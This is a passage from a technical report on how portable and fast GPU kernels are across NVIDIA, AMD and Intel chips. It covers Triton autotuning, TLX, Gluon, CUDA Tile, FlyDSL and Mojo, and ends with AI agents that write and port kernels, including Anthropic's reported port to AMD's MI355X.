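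Hand-tuned code also becomes outdated. FlashAttention-2 was slower than Triton on the B200 because nobody had redesigned it for that chip. Stashuk and colleagues' trick for exponentials should also help less on the GB300, a newer Blackwell system that computes exponentials twice as fast. Their overall lead over FlashAttention-4 there was about 5%, although some gradient checks failed. A specialist may have to repeat much of the tuning for each chip generation, while a compiler update does part of it for users of a kernel language.

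Yadav and colleagues tested Triton 3.4.0, and developers have released several versions since, so the 62% to 70% range may now be too low for ordinary Triton on the B200. The TLX results suggest that the later stages of Triton's compiler can already produce fast Blackwell code. TLX kernels pass through those stages, and Guan and colleagues found that TLX matrix multiplications ran at speeds similar to those of PyTorch's library on the GB200, including on very long, narrow matrices. These kernels took about 200 lines, and their programmers had to specify the jobs of different warps and the barriers between them. Developers can therefore close much of the gap without waiting for the compiler to improve, but they do it by adding hardware instructions that plain Triton was meant to leave out.

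## Speed when a kernel moves to another maker's GPU

Version 1 of vLLM initially ran only on NVIDIA's GPUs because it combined requests at different stages into one batch, and only the CUDA version of FlashAttention could process such batches. vLLM's older attention kernels for AMD, written in C++ and HIP, were hard to adapt, so engineers at AMD, IBM and Red Hat wrote new ones in Triton, according to PyTorch's *Enabling vLLM V1 on AMD GPUs with Triton*. IBM's measurements from this work show that a kernel can keep most of its speed on another maker's chip, but usually only after someone chooses new settings for it.

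### One attention kernel on an A100 and an MI250

In *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* (2025), Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica ran the same Triton attention kernel on NVIDIA's A100 and AMD's MI250, using the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 8B. They compared it with FlashAttention on the A100 and with AMD's version of FlashAttention on the MI250. They also counted the lines of code that differ between the two chips.

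| Attention code | Lines | Lines changed between the A100 and the MI250 |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention and AMD's version of it | 69,197 and 52,489 | 28,050 |
| Triton with hand-picked settings | 1,049 | 161 |
| Triton with autotuning | 1,134 | 0 |
| Plain PyTorch | 29 | 0 |

The line counts make Triton look somewhat better than it is, because the libraries cover more uses than this one kernel. The plain PyTorch version is by far the shortest, but it was 6 to 13 times slower than the libraries.

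The autotuned kernel ran at between 78% and 230% of the CUDA library's speed. It was slowest relative to the library on very large batches of long sequences, which matter to a company that serves many users at once. For one model and sequence length, the autotuner tried 450 combinations of settings, whereas the library had only 30 precompiled versions that fit.

Ringlein and colleagues then ran each chip with the other's best settings. Speed fell by at least 20% in every case. With the MI250's settings, the A100 fell to as little as 7% of the speed it reached with its own. Some of the A100's settings didn't work on the MI250 at all. The source code was portable in all these tests, but a user who also copied the settings could have concluded that Triton was useless on the second chip.

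### How vLLM's Triton kernel caught up with FlashAttention-3

Changing a kernel's settings can't make up for a poor structure. IBM's first Triton kernel for vLLM reached only 19.7% of FlashAttention-3's speed on an H100, according to a later paper by Ringlein and colleagues. They timed Llama 3.1 8B answering one user's 500-token prompt, with answers of up to 12,800 tokens. They improved the kernel in several steps.

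| Change | How it helps | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance handles several prompt tokens, and all the query heads that share the same keys and values | The kernel loads those keys and values once for the whole group | Speed on the H100 rose to 49% of FlashAttention-3's |
| Several instances share the earlier tokens of one sequence, and a second kernel combines their results | The GPU has enough parallel work even with one user | Total time for the longest answers on the H100 fell by more than half |
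| A fixed number of instances, recorded launches and tuned tile sizes | The CPU spends less time launching kernels | Total time fell by about 6% on the H100 and by about half on the MI300 |

The final version ran at 98.6% to 105.9% of FlashAttention-3's speed on the H100. On AMD's MI300, the changes together made the model 5.9 times as fast, though the researchers had no competitive AMD kernel for comparison. These figures are for the whole model, including layers that didn't change, so the speeds of the attention kernels alone may differ by more.

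Most of these improvements came from restructuring the kernel, and the same restructured source ran on both chips. The kernel still needed separate versions for processing prompts and generating text. When the team merged them, speed fell by at least half because Triton's compiler no longer overlapped data loading with arithmetic properly.

vLLM itself doesn't treat the Triton kernel as the fastest choice everywhere. On Blackwell GPUs, it tries FlashInfer and FlashAttention first and Triton third, according to vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support*. On AMD's GPUs, vLLM's *Beyond Porting* (2026) lists Triton as the default fallback and describes a faster option that sends each type of request to a specialised kernel from AITER, AMD's inference library. An older option for AMD combines a Triton kernel for prompts with a HIP kernel for generating text. The HIP kernel supports only certain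 model dimensions, and for others, such as those of Qwen3-235B, vLLM switches to a much slower Triton kernel, as vLLM's *Beyond Porting* explains. In that case Triton lets the model run at all, but at a considerable cost in speed.

### Matrix multiplication and attention on AMD's GPUs

TileLang did about as well on AMD's MI300X as on NVIDIA's chips. Wang and colleagues measured its matrix multiplications at 1.04 times the speed of AMD's library and 1.25 times that of Triton. At the time, TileLang's multiplication relied on AMD's library code or hand-written HIP, so the 1.04 figure partly reflects AMD's work. For multi-head latent attention, TileLang reached 95% of the speed of AITER's hand-written kernel on the MI300X, compared with up to 98% of FlashMLA's speed on the H100. The attention result is better evidence of portability, since the kernel is complicated and specialists wrote the baseline.

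Combining the two multiplication figures puts Triton at about 83% of the AMD library's speed. *tritonBLAS* (Swann, Osama and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from AMD, reports tests on the same chip. Across many matrix shapes, its Triton multiplications were on average 3% faster than PyTorch's, which call AMD's library. But on shapes from the language model Llama 3, they were 13.9% slower on average, which is close to the earlier result.

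Triton can also make up for slower arithmetic by overlapping it with communication between GPUs. *Triton-distributed* (2025) reports that Triton's matrix multiplications on several MI308X GPUs were slightly slower than those of rocBLAS, another AMD library. But two operations that overlapped multiplication with communication ran 1.09 and 1.16 times as fast as AMD's separate libraries for the two tasks.

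A kernel can run at least as fast after moving from NVIDIA to AMD. Zhang and colleagues tuned HSTU, an attention kernel for recommendation models, on AMD's MI350X. Its forward pass started at 45 trillion operations per second and reached 144.8 trillion after they changed the block sizes, the number of concurrent wavefronts and the order of the tiles. Averaged over several sequence lengths, the forward pass was then 1.22 times as fast as the best version on NVIDIA's B200, and the backward pass was 1.80 times as fast. Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts and runs the MI350X at 1,000, which may account for some of the lead.

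The best settings depended on the hardware. The AMD kernels did better with about two pipeline stages, whereas NVIDIA's recent chips can benefit from four to seven because their tile-copying unit handles many loads in advance. More warps per block also helped on AMD because its wavefronts are wider. Even on one chip, a setting could help one kernel and hurt another. In a second attention kernel, for example, choosing a 16 by 16 matrix instruction sped up the forward pass but slowed the backward pass.

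### Results on Intel's GPUs

Triton can work well on GPUs from a third maker, Intel, but it can run badly there without tuning. *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) reports tests on Intel's Max 1550, a data-centre GPU. The baseline was XeTLA, Intel's library of expert-written templates.

| Kernel | Triton's speed relative to XeTLA | Source code |
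|---|---|---|
| Large matrix multiplications | 96% | Triton's tutorial kernel |
| Memory-limited matrix multiplications | 94% | Triton's tutorial kernel |
| FlashAttention-2, forward pass | Within 5% | Tutorial kernel plus one hint about dividing work |
| Attention with stored keys and values in separate pages | Above 95% | A version that assigns work to individual warps |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the source code is portable, but those results depended on a modified compiler. The other two also used additions to the Triton language. The Triton and XeTLA kernels used the same tile sizes, so the comparison isolates the quality of the compiled code, but XeTLA might have been faster with tile sizes chosen for it.

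Without tuning for the new GPU, kernels can run much more slowly. On Intel's Arc Pro B70, a workstation card with a peak of about 160 trillion 16-bit operations per second, Spoczynski and colleagues started with attention kernels that reached only 5 to 15 trillion. AI-driven tuning raised that to 40 to 90 trillion, a gain of 2 to 13.3 times. Settings common on NVIDIA GPUs, such as eight warps per block, left much of the chip idle, and 32 warps worked better for most workloads. The tuned kernels still reached at most 56% of the card's peak.

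Some atomic operations and reductions that work on NVIDIA's GPUs failed to compile for Intel's, and the error messages were too vague for the AI system to fix the code.

### The price of autotuning

Autotuning avoids many of these losses, but the search can take a long time. Ringlein and colleagues' attention kernel took 24.1 hours to tune on each type of GPU, and compilation accounted for about 80% of that time. They had already shortened the search by tuning only for sizes that are powers of two, which cut the number of possible parameter values from 790,000 to 768 per GPU type. A request with 450 tokens, for example, would use the settings for 512.

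Triton's built-in autotuner also lost its results when the program ended, so every restart repeated the search. IBM's DejaVu tool saves the results to disk. Ringlein and colleagues surveyed three collections of AI software, including vLLM, and found that only 16 of 131 Triton kernels used autotuning. Most of the others used settings that programmers had picked by hand for a specific GPU.

Saving the autotuner's results doesn't prevent repeated searches on a server whose input lengths keep changing. If the cache distinguishes every length, a 33-token request needs a new search even after the autotuner has handled 32 tokens. Looking up the saved settings also adds tens of microseconds to each launch, which can cancel the gain from tuning on short requests. Triton's normal launch overhead is already 100 to 300 microseconds, longer than the attention kernel itself takes for sequences below roughly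 1,000 tokens.

vLLM reduces launch overhead by recording a series of launches at start-up and replaying it, a feature called CUDA graphs on NVIDIA and HIP graphs on AMD. The recording fixes each kernel's settings and number of instances. An ordinary kernel would then always launch enough instances for the longest possible request, and the GPU would waste time scheduling those with nothing to do. IBM's kernel instead launches slightly fewer instances than the GPU has multiprocessors, and each instance loops over its share of the work.

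IBM moved the tuning out of the server. Its engineers tune the kernel on simulated requests and turn the results into a few if-else rules. In the published example, NVIDIA GPUs use attention tiles of 64 by 64 for prompts averaging more than 4,096 tokens, and AMD GPUs always use 16 by 32. Such rules cut the time for some short prompts on the H100 by a factor of up to 9.8. They also cover lengths that nobody tested, though the settings they select may not be the best.

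### Predicting the best tile

For matrix multiplication, a formula can replace most of the search. Origami, the model that Zhang and colleagues use on AMD's GPUs, estimates how long each tile size would take and picks the fastest. A search would be impractical for their recommendation models, which use thousands of matrix shapes. At 12 seconds per shape, tuning 5,000 would take almost 17 hours.

Let S be the number of steps along K, which is K divided by the depth of each slice, K_T, rounded up. Loading and computing overlap after the first load, as in the pipelined kernels described earlier, so

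time per tile = first load + ⌈K/K_T⌉ × max(compute, load) + store.

The compute time is the number of matrix instructions per step multiplied by the time for one. The load time is the longest of the times the data takes to pass through the L2 cache, the last-level cache and off-chip memory. If the chip processes the tiles in several rounds, the total time is the time per tile multiplied by the number of rounds.

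The 4096-cubed multiplication shows how the best choice can change with the chip. Each slice is 64 deep, so S is 64. The table gives times in microseconds. It uses peak speeds, divides off-chip bandwidth evenly among the units, and assumes that caches serve 81% of loads for the square tiles and 83% for the larger ones. It ignores the caches' own bandwidth limits.

| | MI350X, 128 × 128 | MI350X, 256 × 128 | B200, 128 × 128 | B200, 256 × 128 |
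|---|---|---|---|---|
| First load, and load per step | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Compute per step | 0.233 | 0.467 | 0.138 | 0.276 |
| Store | 1.05 | 2.10 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
| Time per tile | 16.2 | 32.2 | 9.5 | 19.0 |
| Rounds | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 64 | 67 | 76 |

On the MI350X, the two tile sizes take practically the same time. On the B200, the larger tile takes 14% longer because most of the chip is idle during the last round. A programmer who tuned only on the AMD chip could easily pick the larger tile and lose that time on the NVIDIA chip. The B200 figures are only an illustration, since Zhang and colleagues calibrated Origami for the MI350X.

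On shapes from Meta's production models, Origami's choices ran on average at 93% of the speed of the best kernel found by exhaustive search. The 93% measures speed, so Origami could often miss the best tile and still score well if its choices were nearly as fast.

tritonBLAS uses the same approach for Triton kernels. On an MI300X, Swann and colleagues tested 150,000 shapes and reached 94.7% of the speed from exhaustive search. The two papers share authors, and tritonBLAS incorporates Origami, so the results aren't independent. The tritonBLAS paper counts one fewer step in the loop, S − 1 instead of S. In an ideal pipeline, this leaves out the last computation, while Origami's version slightly overestimates the time when loading is the slower part. With 64 steps, either error is small and unlikely to change the ranking much.

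The prediction takes 50 to 80 microseconds, whatever the size of the matrices. Triton's autotuner took about 12 seconds to try 75 combinations for small matrices, 48 seconds for the 8192-cubed multiplication and 1,384 seconds for the 16384-cubed one. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how often the kernel will run. If the best kernel takes one millisecond and the predicted one runs at 94.7% of its speed, the predicted one takes about 56 microseconds longer per run. A 48-second search then saves as much time as it took after about 860,000 runs. A long training job on many GPUs can reach that number quickly, but a server that keeps receiving new shapes may never reach it for any one of them.

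To support another chip, engineers would mostly need to replace constants such as cache sizes, bandwidths and the speed of matrix instructions. Swann and colleagues did this for the MI350X and saw trends similar to those on the MI300X. Neither paper reports a test on an NVIDIA GPU, which would be the most important test of portability between makers. The method also covers only matrix multiplication, which has regular tiles and predictable memory access, so it is easier to predict than attention over requests of different lengths.

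### Separate settings and separate code

A kernel that needs different tile sizes on each chip can be performance-portable if software chooses them. A user with a new GPU then runs a search or enters some hardware constants instead of rewriting the kernel. The 24 hours of tuning delay a switch to another GPU, but much less than changing 28,000 lines of attention code would.

Hand-written rules are a weaker form of portability. IBM's example has special cases only for NVIDIA and AMD. For long prompts, a GPU from any other maker would get tiles of 16 by 64, which the rules never select for such prompts on NVIDIA or AMD chips. The kernel might give correct results at a fraction of the possible speed, and somebody would have to notice and add a rule. But each chip's rule takes only a few lines, and the algorithm stays in one place, so a bug fix or new feature reaches every chip at once.

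When vLLM uses an AITER kernel on AMD and FlashInfer on NVIDIA, its users can move between the two makers' chips, but the kernels aren't portable. Someone has to write and maintain each one, and a third chip maker has to supply its own or accept the speed of the Triton version. For a company choosing hardware, the useful figure is therefore the tuned shared kernel's speed as a percentage of the best specialised kernel's speed on the same chip. In IBM's tests on the A100 and MI250, the lowest figure was 78%.

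## Hardware-specific extensions and NVIDIA's own tile languages

Meta and the Triton project have added low-level commands to Triton so that programmers can use new hardware features without waiting for its compiler to catch up, but a kernel that uses these commands is harder to move to another maker's chips. NVIDIA has also built its own high-level tile language, whose compiler targets only NVIDIA GPUs.

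### What a compiler has to work out on Hopper and Blackwell

NVIDIA's matrix instructions have grown with each generation, as Guan and colleagues show:

| Generation | Piece of the result per instruction | Threads that cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | 8 × 8 | 8 |
| Ampere | 16 × 8 | 32 (one warp) |
| Hopper | 64 × 8 or wider | 128 (four warps) |
| Blackwell | Up to 256 × 256 | 256, in two thread blocks |

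On Ampere, every warp can run the same code. Each warp loads its inputs, multiplies them and keeps the running totals in its own registers. Triton's compiler was designed for this and normally gives all the warps in a block the same instructions.

Blackwell's matrix instructions run asynchronously and accumulate their results in tensor memory, a separate 256 KB store on each multiprocessor. *TLX.ops* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a fast kernel divides the work among its warps. Some direct the Tensor Memory Accelerator, which copies slices of the inputs into shared memory. Another issues the matrix instructions, and the rest move finished tiles from tensor memory to off-chip memory.

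A plain Triton kernel contains only a loop with two loads and a multiplication, so the compiler has to work out this division of labour by itself. It also has to decide how to use tensor memory. A 128 by 256 tile of 32-bit totals fills half of it, so the matrix unit can start on a second tile while other warps empty the first. A 256 by 256 tile would need less memory traffic, but it would fill tensor memory, and the matrix unit would have to wait for it to be emptied.

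Other decisions involve several thread blocks. When two blocks share a matrix instruction, each must supply the right part of the inputs, and both must issue their instructions in a matching order. The copying unit can also send one slice to several blocks at once, but the compiler must know that those blocks need the same slice. Guan and colleagues argue that a compiler often can't infer these details in a reasonable time.

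Each improvement may be small. Shi and colleagues describe a Blackwell kernel that multiplied a 1,024 × 1,152 matrix by a 1,152 × 12,800 matrix. The engineers cut its running time by 2.2% by letting the hardware signal when a tile was finished, so that the warp issuing matrix instructions could start the next tile immediately. With slices 64 deep, each tile takes 18 steps, compared with 64 in the 4096-cubed example, so delays between tiles matter more. Compiler engineers have to find many gains of this size and work out when each one is safe.

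### Controlling the hardware with Gluon and TLX

Gluon is a lower-level language within the Triton project. It uses Triton's Python syntax and much of its compiler, but the programmer specifies data layouts, shared memory and barriers. In a Gluon matrix multiplication, the programmer can write separate functions for loading, multiplying and storing, then assign warps and registers to each.

Meta's TLX (Triton Low-level Language Extensions) instead adds commands to ordinary Triton. This fragment, simplified from an example by Guan and colleagues, doubles a block of numbers using two groups of warps:

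```python
ready = tlx.alloc_barrier(1, arrive_count=1)
buf = tlx.local_alloc((BLOCK,), tl.float32, 1)
with tlx.async_tasks():
    with tlx.async_task("default"):
        tlx.local_store(buf[0], tl.load(x_ptr + offs))
        tlx.barrier_arrive(ready[0])
    with tlx.async_task(num_warps=1):
        tlx.barrier_wait(ready[0], 0)
        tl.store(y_ptr + offs, 2 * tlx.local_load(buf[0]))
```

The first group copies the numbers into shared memory and signals that they are ready. The second waits for the signal, doubles the numbers and writes them out. If the kernel processed many blocks in a loop, it would need a second barrier to show when the buffer was free again. A mistake with that barrier could overwrite data or make the kernel hang. In plain Triton, the programmer would write only the load, the multiplication and the store.

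In TLX, the compiler still divides each block of numbers among threads and chooses most layouts. If two operations need different layouts, the compiler picks one according to fixed priorities or converts between them. It reports an error if it finds no solution.

TIRx, the representation behind TileLang, offers similar control. According to Apache TVM, programmers can use it to write hardware-specific code that specifies synchronisation, memory placement and what different warps do.

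Gluon and TLX also work on AMD's chips. *Attention Decode on AMD MI450 GPUs* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write an attention kernel for text generation in Gluon, with layouts and data loading chosen for that chip. *Posts by Lixun Zhang* describes a Gluon matrix multiplication on an MI355 whose speed rose from 520 to 1,489 trillion operations per second over ten versions. The final version kept the matrix units busy 99% of the time in its main loop, but it reached only about 65% of the peak rating of the slightly slower MI350X, probably because the MI355 lowers its clock speed under such a heavy load.

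An engineer who knows Gluon can therefore work on either company's chips without learning another language. The kernels are much less portable, because the layouts and instructions in those ten versions suit AMD's matrix units.

### TLX speeds on NVIDIA and AMD

TLX.ops is a library of ready-made TLX kernels. A user can replace a PyTorch matrix multiplication with a single function call, and the library selects the kernel. Shi and colleagues describe five of its kernels, four for matrix multiplication and one for normalisation, written for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and AMD's MI300X and MI350X. The matrix multiplication kernels ran up to 1.4 times as fast as the vendor libraries, cuBLAS and hipBLASLt.

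That figure is the best result across both makers' chips, so it doesn't show how much an average user would gain or how the AMD kernels compare with the NVIDIA ones. AMD is closely involved in the project, and eight of the 18 engineers credited in the announcement work there. The library runs on both makers' GPUs, but much of the code behind its functions is specific to one architecture.

Guan and colleagues make a stronger claim for TLX, that one kernel can serve both NVIDIA and AMD chips while the compiler handles the differences. Their AMD test doesn't establish this because it used only small matrices. On an MI350, TLX matched or slightly exceeded PyTorch's library on square matrices of 256 to 2,048. At peak speed, the MI350X would finish the largest of these in about 7.5 microseconds, so start-up time could hide an inefficient main loop. The H100 tests used much larger matrices. PyTorch's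 *Triton Plugin Extensions* also reports that TLX matches or exceeds vendor libraries on both chips.

AMD used TLX to write a kernel that multiplies matrices and then applies a gate, which turns each result x into x + xy, where y comes from another matrix. The kernel starts loading the y values while the last multiplications are still running, so they arrive before the gate uses them. The same early load could work on an NVIDIA chip, but a programmer would have to fit it into a different schedule.

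Since the 3.7 release of PyTorch's Triton package, users have been able to load TLX into standard Triton as a plugin, so they no longer need Meta's separate version of the compiler. This makes TLX easier to adopt, but someone still has to write a good kernel for each chip.

### CUDA Tile and a second route from Triton

NVIDIA introduced CUDA Tile with CUDA 13.1 in December 2025. Its Python version, cuTile, looks much like Triton, but a load specifies a tile's position and shape instead of a block of addresses. With 128-by-64 tiles, for example, position (3, 2) covers rows 384 to 511 and columns 128 to 191, counting from zero. The compiler decides how many threads to use and what each one does.

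cuTile programs compile to CUDA Tile IR, an intermediate representation that describes operations on whole tiles. *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) presents it as a new virtual instruction set alongside PTX, which describes the work of individual threads. NVIDIA's tools first convert the program into a compact binary form called bytecode. A program called `tileiras` can then compile the bytecode for a particular GPU, or the driver can do it when the program runs.

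CUDA Tile first supported Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA added the Ampere and Ada generations in CUDA 13.2 in March 2026. CUDA 13.3 added Hopper and a C++ version of the language, which NVIDIA describes as portable across its own GPU architectures. The language also has a Julia version, and NVIDIA's *Introducing CUDA Rust* (2026) describes two ways to write kernels in Rust, one of them based on tiles. Speed still varies between chips, as cuTile's attention results on the B200 and RTX PRO 6000 showed.

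Triton users can reach Tile IR through a separate backend that NVIDIA is developing within the Triton project. The usual NVIDIA backend breaks blocks into threads and produces PTX, while the new one keeps the blocks whole and passes them to NVIDIA's tile compiler. Users switch it on with an environment variable, without rewriting the kernel. When NVIDIA announced it, the backend worked only on Blackwell and lacked some of Triton's operations. NVIDIA planned to add support for older chips later.

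Kernels that calculate a separate address for every element ran slowly on NVIDIA's new backend, at least with CUDA 13.1. NVIDIA recommends tensor descriptors instead, which Intel's GPUs also need for good speed. Switching to descriptors for NVIDIA's backend may therefore also speed up kernels on Intel's GPUs.

NVIDIA has published much of the system, but not the part that produces machine code:

| Part | Availability |
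|---|---|
| Tile IR's operations and bytecode format, with tests | Open source |
| cuTile Python | Open source |
| Triton backend for Tile IR | Open source |
| `tileiras` | Included in the CUDA Toolkit |
| Run-time compiler for Tile IR | Included in NVIDIA's driver |

NVIDIA released the Tile IR code on 4 December 2025, according to *NVIDIA open-sources CUDA Tile IR on GitHub* (Gülen, 2025). NVIDIA documents only its own GPUs as targets. Another company could build a backend for a different chip, but it would have to write and maintain the compiler itself.

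### Whether CUDA Tile makes leaving easier

There is a good technical case that NVIDIA's tile model makes GPU code easier to port to other vendors' chips. A tile program doesn't specify a warp size or which thread holds which number, so it avoids many of the problems that arise when programmers translate CUDA for AMD's GPUs. Tile IR also uses MLIR, the compiler framework behind Triton. AMD and Intel already use MLIR, so their engineers could reuse existing tools to convert tile operations for their own chips and check the results with the published tests.

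NVIDIA also released the Tile IR code under the Apache 2.0 licence with LLVM's exceptions, which lets other companies modify and redistribute it. The CUDA Toolkit's ban on translating compiled output for other platforms doesn't appear to cover bytecode generated with the open-source tools. Bytecode from NVIDIA's C++ compiler could be riskier to translate, because it is output of the toolkit.

But NVIDIA controls how Tile IR develops. NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR* says the project doesn't accept outside contributions, and its version numbers follow those of the CUDA Toolkit. AMD could make its own copy and add an operation for its chips, but it couldn't get that operation into the official version. If NVIDIA added an operation for its next GPU, AMD would have to find an equivalent or leave programs that use it unsupported.

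The Triton backend also moves important optimization work into NVIDIA's software. When Triton compiles to PTX, its open-source compiler chooses layouts and overlaps loading with arithmetic, and other chip makers can study or reuse that code. When it compiles to Tile IR, NVIDIA's compiler makes more of these decisions. Triton kernels stay as portable as before, but improvements to NVIDIA's compiler help only NVIDIA's users.

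NVIDIA is making it easier to combine tile programs with the rest of CUDA. *Combine Tile Code and SIMT Library Calls in One Kernel* (2026) covers kernels that use tiles for most of their work and call thread-level library functions for the rest. Porting such a kernel to another vendor's chip would require both a tile compiler for that chip and replacements for those functions.

For now, CUDA Tile probably does more to keep its programmers on NVIDIA than to help them leave. That would change if another large chip maker shipped and maintained a fast Tile IR backend. Programmers who want to be able to switch hardware can write in Triton and use Tile IR only as a backend, since they can still compile the same source for AMD or Intel GPUs.

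### FlyDSL and Mojo

AMD has also built a specialised language, the Python-based FlyDSL, in which programmers divide tiles among wavefronts and threads, choose matrix instructions and decide where to synchronise. As an example, *Accelerating PyTorch on AMD GPUs with FlyDSL* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention kernel in which one wavefront turns scores into weights while another uses the matrix units on a different tile. The programmer writes this schedule in the kernel, without changing the compiler.

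PyTorch's FlyDSL kernels run only on AMD's MI350 series. These were the average speeds for individual operations:

| Operation | Compared with | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | The faster of PyTorch's library and Triton | 1.10 |
| Grouped matrix multiplication | Triton | 1.20 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | PyTorch's library | 1.58 |
| 4-bit matrix multiplication | PyTorch's library | 1.68 |

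The first result is the most useful for judging what specialisation adds, because its baseline was the better of two alternatives for each matrix shape. Whole requests in vLLM ran up to 1.13 times as fast with 16-bit numbers and up to 3.01 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. The 4-bit figure is much higher than the average gain for individual multiplications, so it depends heavily on the model, the number of users or the baseline.

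Model code doesn't have to change. PyTorch uses a FlyDSL kernel where one is available and fast enough, and otherwise keeps its existing kernels. PyTorch users can benefit from FlyDSL and still switch to another vendor's chips later, but developers who write FlyDSL kernels directly are more closely tied to AMD.

Modular developed Mojo, a Python-like language, for programming chips from several makers. The company says developers want portability and precise control without switching languages (Modular, 2025). Programmers can write general code in Mojo and add versions for particular chips, and the compiler selects the right version. They don't have to learn FlyDSL for AMD and another language for NVIDIA, but they still have to write the chip-specific parts.

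*Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, by maderix, reports that Mojo reached a 1.0 beta in May 2026. It also cites a 2025 paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory that found Mojo broadly competitive with CUDA and HIP on memory-limited kernels. This is useful evidence of portability, but memory bandwidth caps the speed of all three languages on such kernels, so they are an easier test than large matrix multiplications. Mojo has since become part of Qualcomm, which makes its own AI chips. Lattner's warning about OpenAI and Triton, that users would depend on a competitor's priorities, could now apply to Mojo as well.

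### Do the fastest kernels have to be portable?

Patrick Toulme argued in 2026 that the best kernels will never be portable. His example was grouped matrix multiplication on Google's TPU and NVIDIA's Blackwell. In this operation, one kernel does many multiplications of different sizes. Models with many experts, each a separate set of weights, use it because they send different tokens to different experts.

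Suppose 1,000 tokens go to four experts in groups of 700, 200, 90 and 10, and each expert's weights form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. With tiles of 128 by 256, the groups need six, two, one and one rows of 16 tiles, or 160 tiles in total. A B200 has 148 multiprocessors, so if each handles one tile at a time, the last 12 tiles run in a second round that leaves most of the chip idle. The programmer might use smaller tiles or split some of the work differently.

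A TPU core has a few large matrix units and works through the tiles in sequence, so it doesn't have this problem. The programmer has to concentrate on ordering the work so that each expert's tokens are processed together while its weights are on the chip and the next expert's weights are loading. The expert with ten tokens still needs 33.5 MB of 16-bit weights, and fetching them takes much longer than the arithmetic. The fastest kernels for the two chips do the same mathematics but would share little scheduling code.

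The example supports Toulme's argument when chips differ this much, but "never" is too strong as a general claim. Programmers once had to write software pipelining by hand, and Triton and TileLang now do it automatically. TileLang can also arrange warp specialisation for Hopper, and PyTorch says Meta is working on automatic warp specialisation for Triton. Compilers can catch up with hand-written code on an established chip, but by then a newer chip may have introduced another feature, and its best kernels will again be specialised.

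The main reply to Toulme is that most kernels don't need to be as fast as possible. The FlyDSL results give a rough idea of the slowdown on AMD. If grouped multiplication takes 40% of a model's running time with FlyDSL, and Triton's version takes 1.2 times as long, the whole model takes 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as long. A company with a few GPUs may accept an 8% slowdown to avoid maintaining another kernel. A company with 10,000 would need about 800 more GPUs to make up for it, so it could easily justify maintaining the extra kernel.

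NVIDIA estimates that matrix multiplication and attention account for more than 90% of the computation in language-model inference. A company could therefore have portable code for hundreds of small operations and still depend on a few specialised kernels for most of its speed. It would have to rewrite only those few kernels for each new chip.

*TorchTLX* (Shi, Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of PyTorch's compiler that follows this approach. Most of the compiler is independent of the hardware, but important matrix multiplications, attention kernels and the operations around them can have versions for particular NVIDIA and AMD chips. Autotuning can compare these versions with PyTorch's existing kernels. The specialised kernels gave speed-ups of up to 1.2 times, and combining more operations gave speed-ups of up to 1.5 times. The model's source code stays the same on both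 makers' chips, but engineers have to keep writing and testing the specialised versions.

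## Kernels written and ported by AI models

AI models now write many of the chip-specific kernels that used to require a specialist. Porting has been expensive largely because few engineers know the new chip well, so a model that does the work in days could remove much of the cost of leaving NVIDIA. There is good evidence that models can port single kernels, but much less that they can port whole systems.

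### How an agent writes a kernel

A model's first attempt at a kernel often fails to compile, gives wrong answers or runs slowly. Researchers therefore connect the model to a compiler, a set of tests and a real chip, and let it revise the kernel.

*AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes et al., 2026) describes a system in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra replaces Triton's compiler. The model reads a Triton kernel and writes PTX for an NVIDIA chip. The surrounding software assembles the PTX, checks for memory errors and compares the output with the Triton kernel's on random inputs, including numbers chosen to cause overflow or loss of precision. It then times the PTX kernel and profiles it with Nsight Compute.

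The model uses these measurements to find what is slowing the kernel down, and plans a change. Several subagents each write their own version of the change. Versions that pass every check and run faster go into the next round. The search ends when the budget, about $15 for the harder kernels, runs out.

Xe-Forge, built by Spoczynski and colleagues for Intel's GPUs, uses an AI model to try to make working Triton kernels faster. It checks in turn whether each new version is valid Python, follows the hardware's rules, gives the right results and runs faster than the original. The model gets a specific message about the first check that fails. If a version specifies 24 warps, for instance, the message lists the allowed powers of two. Xe-Forge also provides 84 rules and examples for Intel's GPUs, because the model's training data lacks many of these details. If an optimisation stage never produces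 a version that passes, the system keeps the code it had before.

### Anthropic's port to AMD's MI355X

The most prominent case of AI porting comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Its co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, joined AMD's chief executive on stage in San Francisco on 23 July 2026, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026). Brown said that one engineer had connected a rack of MI355X chips to Claude, told it to bring up the machine and left for the weekend. He said a graph of the speed of Anthropic's leading model kept "going up and up and up", according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*.

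The task was to get Anthropic's internal inference software running on AMD's hardware, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. According to 李, in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*, the team had expected a big project, and AMD had supplied the rack.

Anthropic gave more detail in November, in a presentation to investors before its planned stock-market listing. Sina's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports these points:

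| Question | What Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|
| Which AI did the work | Claude Mythos Preview |
| What it ported | Prompt processing for one of Anthropic's models |
| Target chip | AMD's MI355X |
| Time | About three days, against 6 to 12 months by traditional methods |
| Who wrote the kernels | Claude ported or wrote close to 100% of them, with little human help |
| Speed | A "usable" level, with no figure |

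According to a footnote in the presentation, the result covers only prompt processing, not training, the full inference process or every optimisation. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs* (Downing, 2026) describes the same scope. None of these accounts includes the name of the model that Claude ported, the number of kernels, the language Claude wrote them in or a comparison of their speed with NVIDIA's chips. They also leave out how Anthropic tested the kernels and what the computing time cost.

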